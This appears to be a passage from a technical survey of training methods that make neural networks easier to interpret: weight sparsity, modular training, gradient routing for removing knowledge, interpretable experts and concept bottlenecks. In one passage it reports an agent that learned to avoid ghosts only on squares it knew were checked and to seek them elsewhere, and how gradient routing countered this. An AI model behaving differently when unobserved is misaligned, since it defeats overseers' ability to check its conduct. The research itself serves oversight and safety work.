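Pruning is a kind of training. It searches through thousands of nodes for a combination that gives the right answers, and it may find one that the intact model does not rely on. A researcher who replicated the work in February 2026 found that this happens.

The replication used models trained on simple English stories and studied three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but on the question task the advantage was slight and appeared in only two of the sparse models. Many of the circuits also looked easy to understand, but further checks gave reasons to distrust them.

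One check replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A good score from a few dozen nodes therefore does not prove that the model had a circuit for the task. The method did distinguish the two tasks, since the real one needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

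Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node was positive for male names and close to zero otherwise in the full model, but negative for female names in the pruned model. Another node identified questions only in the pruned model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned head still worked because the nodes it copied from were active almost only on names.

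Most worryingly, many pruned circuits failed on new inputs. The two-name prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged ...", where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The bracket strings that satisfied both Equal-Count and Nested had the same ambiguity. On prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts. Those circuits implemented the wrong rule, although the full model mostly implemented the right one.

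The replication set removed nodes to zero, whereas the original set them to their average. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The failures therefore do not show how often the original circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues had said that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which irrelevant nodes take values from other inputs and nodes with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable.

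The critique weakens the 16-fold figure, which compares the outputs of a pruning method that can find circuits the model doesn't use. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with a more faithful method. But the critique doesn't show that sparse training fails. The zero weights in a sparse model are still zero, so a researcher has far fewer connections to trace, whatever the pruning method finds.

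*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much such details matter. Removing nodes shrinks the activations, and layer normalisation then scales up what remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang prevented this by capping each normalisation step's amplification at its level in the full model. Zhang also required the circuits to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, and compared them only at equal faithfulness.

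With these precautions, Zhang tested a way to get a sparse network that takes less compute: train an image classifier normally, delete 70 or 90 per cent of its weights, and train it a little more to recover its accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits did not shrink. In the dense model, the circuit for recognising one class contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average. In the main sparse models, it was between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points larger. Sparse weights alone evidently do not guarantee simple circuits. The language models of Gao and colleagues were much sparser and became sparse while they were still learning, which gave training more opportunity to organise their computation around the limit. But Zhang's networks processed images instead of code, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of timing.

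### Reading one weight at a time

Another test of sparse training uses no pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could understand a single weight across all of the model's training text, without first choosing a task.

Researchers set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function returned true whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

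To score a function $f$, let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Let $\Delta_f$ be the rise that remains after the researchers restore the weight only where $f$ is true, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ the rise that remains after they restore it only where $f$ is false. Then

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\; \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right).$$

If $f$ describes a weight well, restoring the weight where $f$ is true should repair nearly all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere should repair almost none. For the "import" weight, these figures were 100 per cent and 0 per cent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions.

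They applied the test to Gao and colleagues' Python model, to a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column uses the strictest criterion, under which a weight passes only if its average score on ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
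|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share a design and training data. By the strict measure, the sparse model had about six times the dense model's proportion of interpretable weights. The dense models' scores mostly collapsed on new text, which suggests that many of their descriptions fitted chance features of the original sample. Some reported figures are higher. The paper's summary gives 12–31 per cent for sparse models. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35 per cent for sparse models and 5–9 per cent for dense ones. These conference figures match the column for a single new sample.

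Part of the gap may arise because a dense model divides its computation among many more weights, so most have tiny effects that are hard to describe reliably. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the strict test.

Examining single weights sometimes revealed more detail than examining neurons. One neuron in the Python model responded mainly to numbers. The descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights covered separate cases, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

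Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the strict test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short function cannot express, since the functions used only nearby tokens and could not, for example, track whether a string was still open. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, and may not explain what the weight does in those cases.

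### Using a sparse model to check other tools

A model with readable parts can provide known answers for testing tools meant for ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer for this purpose and published it in October 2026. Its weights are dense, and its small circuits (a median of 12 neurons) come from TopK activations instead.

Since the neurons in this model were already mostly interpretable, Korznikov and colleagues could test whether sparse autoencoders and transcoders would rediscover them. The autoencoder reconstructed an MLP layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the layer's input. They gave both tools the correct numbers of total and active features, then compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest direction the tool had learned. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465, on a scale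 where 1 is a perfect match.

The transcoder scored below 1, recovering the neurons only approximately, even though it had the right size and sparsity and its equations had the same form as the layer it was imitating. Researchers don't know the right size, sparsity or form in advance when they apply such tools to an ordinary language model, which is one reason to want models that need less decoding.

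### Bridges from sparse models to dense ones

Few developers will use 100 times the compute to get a readable model, and the OpenAI team does not expect them to. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls interpretable pretraining a downside that they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. Gao and colleagues would like to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger systems. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

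Bridges are a first attempt at this. Gao and colleagues took a finished dense model and trained a sparse model alongside it, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP layer. An encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder turns them back. The training loss has four parts:

- the sparse model's ordinary error in predicting the next token;
- the error of each translation, in both directions;
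- the difference from the dense model's predictions when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same difference when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The last two parts push the sparse model to do similar work to the dense model at each stage, as well as reach the same answer. A four-layer transformer has eight such stages, so there are 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers. To save computation, the researchers trained only on runs that switch between sparse and dense layers once.

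They then used the sparse model to steer the dense one. In the sparse model they found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark. They calculated how that channel would change if a string had opened with a single mark instead of a double one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test changed a channel that distinguished `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which needs a new line, and had the intended effect, but a weaker one.

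The results cover only two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model. They show that a bridge can carry a meaningful change from one model to the other, but this could happen even if the two models computed the answer in somewhat different ways. Bridged models also still require the extra compute of sparse training. To reduce it, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

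In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the dense model's weights, which takes much less training. They approximate each matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. After they rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and adjusted the nonzero values, the loss was 3.44. A sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion tokens of text instead of 21 million.

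The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. These results count against sparse pretraining as Yan and colleagues did it, with about 68 per cent of weights set to zero and no activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues' models had far sparser weights and also had sparse activations.

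### Sparse attention in existing models

Further training can also make part of an existing model sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this to the links between tokens. In standard attention, softmax never reduces an earlier token's share to exactly zero. They added a gate $A_{ij}$ that either opens the link from token $j$ to token $i$ or blocks it completely. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's usual query and key and $\sigma$ converts their dot product into a number between 0 and 1.

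Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at or below a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}(\theta) \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_\ell|$ for the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. The algorithm adjusts the balance automatically. When the loss is below the limit, it presses harder for sparsity, and when the loss rises above the limit, it gives more weight to prediction. A fixed penalty would instead require the developer to guess the right strength in advance.

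| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, with perplexity about 2 per cent higher for GPT-2 and 4 per cent higher for OLMo. A typical head in GPT-2 had fewer than one active link per token after training, so it copied nothing at most positions. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. To convert it, Draye and colleagues needed to train only a small set of added weights.

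The sparse models also had smaller circuits. In a task that required GPT-2 to repeat a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Most of the nine attended to a single token at a fixed distance, as researchers expect of heads that copy. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. When Draye and colleagues traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", they found that five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, while more than forty carried the same share in the original.

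The faithfulness problem applies here too. For each model, Draye and colleagues replaced the removed parts with zeros and with averages, then reported the smaller resulting circuit. The replication of weight-sparse training had shown that the smaller circuit may be less faithful. But the number of active links doesn't depend on the choice between zeros and averages, because a closed gate blocks information in the full model too.

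Sparse attention makes it easier to see where information moves but not what each neuron computes, because the MLPs remain dense. The extra training may also have changed how the model works. But the converted model performs nearly as well as the original, so a developer could deploy it directly. The circuits researchers find would then belong to the model people use, with no need for a bridge to translate them.

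## Penalties and gradient routing that divide a network into modules

Dividing a network into modules is another way to make its circuits easier to find. A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and very little with the rest of the network. Weight sparsity limits how many connections a network has but not where they go, so a few thousand scattered connections can still link every part to every other part.

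A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million possible connections. If the layer is divided into four equal modules with no connections between them, each module has 250 × 250 = 62,500 connections. A researcher who knows that a behaviour depends on one particular module has to search only a sixteenth of the original connections. If the behaviour depends on all four modules, the researcher has to search a quarter of them. Modules therefore help most when each does a separate job, which separating the weights does not guarantee.

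### Penalising long connections

*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives neurons positions and penalizes long connections. Neurons in an artificial network ordinarily have no positions, and shuffling them within a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. In a brain, a long connection uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal.

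The neurons of each layer sit at equal intervals along a line, with positions $x$ from 0 to 1, and neighbouring layers lie a fixed distance $y$ apart. The length of a connection between neurons at $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y,$$

where $A$ sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum_i d_i\,|w_i| + y\sum_j |b_j|\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $w_i$ are the weights, $b_j$ are the biases and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $A = 0$, every connection has length $y$ and the penalty becomes $\lambda y\,(\sum|w_i| + \sum|b_j|)$. This is a standard L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever they are.

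With $A = 2$ and $y = 0.1$, a short connection from position 0.50 to 0.55 has length 0.2, and a long one from 0.10 to 0.90 has length 1.7. If both have a weight of 0.5, the short one adds 0.10 to the penalty and the long one adds 0.85 (before multiplying by $\lambda$). The penalty also pulls the long connection's weight towards zero 8.5 times as hard, so training keeps that connection only if it is much more useful than the short one. With $A = 0$, each would add 0.05.

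Gradient descent can get stuck with two strongly connected neurons at opposite ends of their layers. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore picks the neurons with the largest total weights and looks for the swap within the layer that would shorten their connections most. Swapped neurons keep their weights, so the network still computes the same function.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small problems with a known structure. One network had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which have no inputs in common, and it split into two separate modules. Another had to compute $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$. In one of its later layers, the only active neuron closely tracked the sum under the square root. A network that learned to combine reorderings of four objects used nine active input neurons, as one would expect from group theory for a solution based on 3 × 3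 matrices. One of the nine encoded whether a reordering was even or odd.

The method left classification accuracy at 100 per cent on the algorithmic tasks and lowered it from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It raised the error on the three formula tasks by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though the error remained small.

BIMT makes a network's structure visible in a diagram. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested on MNIST networks whether it also helps with circuit discovery. An automated search used activation patching from images of an 8 to images of a 3 to find the neurons that detect circles. A second search used 4s and 9s to look for neurons that detect straight lines. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the circuit's output scores and the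 whole network's, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

| Training method | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines | Sparsity of the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty. BIMT produced a clearly better circuit for circles, but its advantage for straight lines was well within the margin of error. It shortened the searches by only about 2 per cent compared with training without a penalty. Swapping neurons raised the memory needed for training by about half. Nainani warns that forcing a network into modules could leave every neuron in them polysemantic.

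### Rewarding connections within a module

BIMT lets modules emerge wherever short connections are useful. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, fixed them in advance. They divided a layer's inputs and outputs into equal groups, paired each input group with an output group, and measured how much of the layer's weight lay within these pairs:

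$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, I_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to output $j$, $I_{ij}$ is 1 if both belong to the same module and 0 otherwise, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss. If a layer has two weights of 0.9 within modules and two of 0.3 between them, then $C = 1.62/1.80 = 0.9$. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves $C$ unchanged, so training cannot lower this penalty by shrinking all the weights equally, as it can with L1. It has to make the weights within modules larger relative to those between them.

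Ordinary networks score poorly on this measure. When Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) into two groups, $C$ was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. With the penalty, starting from arbitrary groups worked as well as starting from the algorithm's groups, so they used arbitrary ones.

They then searched for the circuit behind each class by removing connections that did not contribute. The effects varied by model and dataset:

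- On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with the penalty had an accuracy above 95 per cent on every class. The circuits in an ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average, so the penalty made circuits more than a third smaller.
- On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits were between 8 and 68 per cent larger, depending on the digit.
- A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number) perfectly while $C$ reached 1 in every part of the model. It appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.
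- In GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the input weights of most MLP layers could become more modular than the output weights before performance suffered.

Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size only in the two image networks, because removing connections one at a time takes a lot of compute. The evidence for smaller circuits therefore comes from networks that were already easy to search.

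### Choosing where the network learns something

Neither penalty lets a designer choose what each module will contain. Gradient routing does. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues leave the network's predictions alone during training but block part of the gradient, so that chosen examples update only a chosen region. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

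$$\tilde{a} = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and "stop" keeps a value but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to $a$, so the output is unchanged. But the gradient gets through only where $m = 1$. The designer chooses a mask for each kind of data, and intermediate values of $m$ weaken a gradient without blocking it.

In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress MNIST digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They let the digits 0–4 update only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5–9 only the last 16, and added an L1 penalty on the compressed code. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default. A network trained to compress only half of the digits can usually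 redraw the other half too, because digits share many features.

Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, in layers 6 to 18, blocked the gradient to all but one channel of the residual stream wherever the next token was " California". After training, the output direction closest to that channel was the one for " California", as intended. The next closest included those for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although these words had received no special treatment. Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

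Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". They propose that the labelled examples first create a useful feature in the chosen region. The feature then helps to predict related unlabelled examples, which lowers the loss on those examples and weakens the training signal for other parts of the network to learn the same thing.

Absorption matters most when a designer wants to remove knowledge but can't find all the relevant data. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and sent what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When every such story was labelled, leaving those stories out of training worked better. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than this filtering did. Gradient routing also worsened performance on other stories, and this effect grew with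 the amount of data routed.

A larger test shows that the separation can be incomplete. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning then repaired most of the general damage. Even after retraining on two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The neurons held more biology than other knowledge, but the rest of the model also depended on them.

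Routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts on a small grid. They could see which it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were checking. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares but seek out nearby ghosts on unchecked ones. They instead gave the agent a separate sub-network for each target, routed the training updates from checked episodes to the matching sub-network, and used only the diamond sub-network after training. With 5 per cent of squares checked, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. The approach worked partly because the diamond sub-network could act sensibly alone, which a module in a more complex agent might not be able to do.

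### Larger models and missing labels

Blocking gradients at the activations cuts off part of the learning signal to earlier layers, and it still allows changes to the weights that read from the blocked neurons. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead calculated all the gradients normally and then set the gradients of some weights to zero. They also switched off the target region while the model learned from a sample of ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

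Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After they deleted this region, the model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data with the same general performance. Restoring its performance on biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that was trained normally and then put through an unlearning method to remove biology recovered it in 50 steps. The routed model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same performance on general text.

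In a second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to one region. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted that region, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The gradients also gave some direct support for absorption, because unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish region. However, its updates to the other weights were not much smaller than those from English text.

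Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to each layer for every restricted subject:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \text{core}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 when it is switched on. A batch of virology text uses both the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the 800-million-parameter model). More frequent core updates help the model learn virology but leave more of the subject in the core.

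The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means equal performance, and a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. With complete labels, GRAM and LoRA both did about as well as filtering. LoRA trains small added sets of weights for each subject on top of a frozen, filtered model. When the researchers hid half the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85.

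GRAM also makes one model adjustable. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations after a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each combination. Switching on all four modules did not weaken any of them, but combining LoRA's additions made performance worse. The modules added at most 10 per cent to the active MLP parameters, and training took no more computing than training an ordinary model.

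As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those with virology removed fell further behind ordinary models on that subject. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger of these models still had more knowledge of virology than the smaller ones. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they don't yet know whether the separation would last through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Their missing labels were also random, whereas in practice a classifier may miss the more unusual documents, which a module might absorb less well.

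### Experts designed to be readable

Many large language models already have a kind of module. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many smaller networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but developers usually train the router to spread work evenly, which does not give each expert a clear subject. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that performance drops severely when an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is restricted to some of its experts for a subject such as mathematics. Experts in such models tend to specialise in low-level syntax.

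Wang and colleagues trained a model called EMO so that groups of experts would form around broad subjects without anyone naming the subjects in advance. They found groups for areas such as mathematics and code. According to Ai2, the research institute that released the model, 12.5 per cent of the experts are enough for nearly full performance on a given task. This makes the groups useful modules, but a group that handles all of mathematics may still contain many circuits that are hard to interpret.

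Other designs aim for readable experts directly. In their survey of interpretable architectures, Gao and colleagues describe three approaches:

- Simplify each expert. MoE-X uses ReLU to keep most of the activations inside an expert at zero.
- Make experts so numerous that each could represent a single feature. MONET and MxD build hundreds of thousands of tiny experts from a much smaller set of shared parts. For example, 500 possible first halves and 500 second halves would give 250,000 combinations.
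- Give the router information about meaning, such as the task or the language family of the text.

The main risk with so many experts is that the router may send most tokens to a few of them and leave others almost untrained. Forcing it to use them evenly doesn't guarantee that each expert will have a particular job. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) proposes grouping examples whose gradients are compatible, so that each expert learns from data that would change it in similar ways. This improved accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned language models to classify English text. But examples with compatible gradients may not share a topic, so better accuracy is not evidence that people can tell what an expert does.

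### Do separate weights have separate meanings?

The diagram of the modular addition network trained with BIMT shows three distinct modules, but a researcher could not explain the network's answers by studying one module alone. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects errors, but a majority of three should usually survive the loss of one voter. It seems more likely that each module supplied something the others lacked.

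Golechha and colleagues tested how separate the modules were by running networks with only one module switched on, and then with only that module switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. But modules also handled several classes. The one for ships helped with aeroplanes and birds, and the researchers guessed afterwards that this was because all three have pointed fronts. In GPT-2 Small, the penalty reduced the share of examples that relied on all four modules from about 30 per cent to about 1 per cent. The modules had become more independent, but the test did not identify a subject for any of them.

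Sources also disagree about whether the penalty makes modules specialise. Golechha and colleagues said in February 2025 that it did, but Roland and colleagues cite the same work as reporting smaller circuits without more specialisation. The finding that circuits get smaller is safer to rely on.

Gradient routing avoids some of this uncertainty because the designer assigns a subject to each region and can test the assignment by deleting the region. But a region with a known subject can still have uninterpretable neurons. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own module. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always active and 8,000 others, of which each article used 100, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Switching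 from an article's neurons to those of the most similar article removed most facts found only in the first article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the first article.

But 6 million articles share those 8,000 neurons. Each neuron belongs to the modules of about 75,000 articles, chosen without regard to their subjects. A researcher can remove what the model learned from one article without knowing what any of the 100 neurons in that article's module represents.

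## Training a network to follow a prescribed structure

Readable structure sometimes appears in networks without encouragement. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers who inspected early recurrent networks found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation. Sparsity and modularity make readable circuits more likely, but they don't specify the steps of a computation. A designer who already knows how a task should be done can train the network to follow chosen steps or to base its answers on chosen concepts.

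### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training. The designer first writes a causal model, a small program that sets out which quantities determine which others. For adding three digits $a$, $b$ and $c$, it might be

$$S = a + b, \qquad y = S + c.$$

A network could get every sum right without ever computing $S$. It might add $b$ and $c$ first, for example. To make it compute $S$, the designer uses activation patching during training:

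1. Choose a place in the network to hold $S$, such as 20 neurons in a middle layer.
2. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 7), and save the activations of those neurons.
3. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the 20 neurons with the saved activations.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model. $S$ comes from the source and is 9, while $c$ comes from the base and is 3, so the output is 12.
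5. Treat 12 as the right answer and adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to it.

The swap separates networks that give identical answers on ordinary inputs:

| What the 20 neurons contribute | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 |
| $a$ only | 9 |
| $b + c$ | 13 |
| $a + b + c$ | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 |

Over all pairs of a base $x$ and a source $x'$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{x,\,x'} \ell\big(N_{\text{swap}}(x, x'),\; C_{\text{swap}}(x, x')\big),$$

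where $N_{\text{swap}}$ and $C_{\text{swap}}$ are the outputs of the network and the causal model after the swap. The gradient flows back through both runs, so the weights below the chosen neurons learn from both inputs. If the loss is zero, every swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model. Even then, the guarantee covers only the chosen variable. The network may add $a$ to $b$ in any way it likes.

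In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the two outputs agree, here called swap accuracy. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computed logical AND correctly for all four inputs, but its swap accuracy was 81.25 per cent. A single training update raised it to 100 per cent.

### Gains on three tasks

The first task used a grid of four handwritten digits. The network had to read the top-right digit if the top-left digit was 0–3, the bottom-left digit if it was 4–6, and the bottom-right digit if it was 7–9. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training images (for example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right), and the test measured whether the network could handle them there. Geiger and colleagues assigned a quarter of an early layer to each of the four digits.

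| Training method | Correct answers | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with image quarters swapped to make new examples | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Activation swaps within one position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Activation swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The third row suggests that the gain came from supplying combinations missing from the training images. Swaps between positions put the activations for a 2, for example, in the top-right position, where the training images never had one. Adding well-chosen examples, made by swapping parts of the images, supplied the same combinations and worked almost as well on this task.

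The second task was to follow commands in a grid world. The best version also trained small classifiers to read the causal model's variables from the matching activations. It raised exact matches from 42 to 75 per cent for new combinations involving size, but only from 0 to 15 per cent for new directions.

The third task gives better evidence that the method changes the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Training on extra examples produced perfect answers but very low swap accuracy. Interchange intervention training brought both answer accuracy and swap accuracy close to 100 per cent.

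The designer also has to choose where in the network to place each variable. In BERT, layers 6 and later worked much better than the earliest ones, while in the pointer task, layers near the output didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different mappings can give different results.

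### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Sometimes a designer knows which concepts should matter but not how to combine them. A concept bottleneck model prescribes only the concepts. The designer can train its two parts, one that scores the concepts and a second that answers from the scores, either separately or together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}},$$

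where $L_{\text{concept}}$ compares the scores with human labels. If the network scores a concept wrongly, an expert can correct the score and get a new answer.

This works only if each score represents the concept it is named after. Suppose a network has to say whether a handwritten digit is odd, and its only concept is "this is a 4". A plain "no" would reveal little about the digit, but the score is a probability. It might be 0.04 for a 9, which looks a little like a 4, and 0.01 for a 0, so the second part can learn that 0.04 means "odd". The concept unit then carries information that its name does not describe, which is called leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an odd-or-even task of this kind, in which uninformative concepts still led to high accuracy.

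*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $\hat{c}$ stands for the concept scores, $c$ for their yes-or-no versions and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$. If half the images marked "no" are odd, the "no" leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the exact probability then settles the question, each of those images leaks one bit.

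The concept loss doesn't prevent this, because it rewards a unit for containing the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this argument and adds that leakage weakens interventions as well as interpretation. An expert who corrects a score may erase hidden information that the second part was using and make the answer worse.

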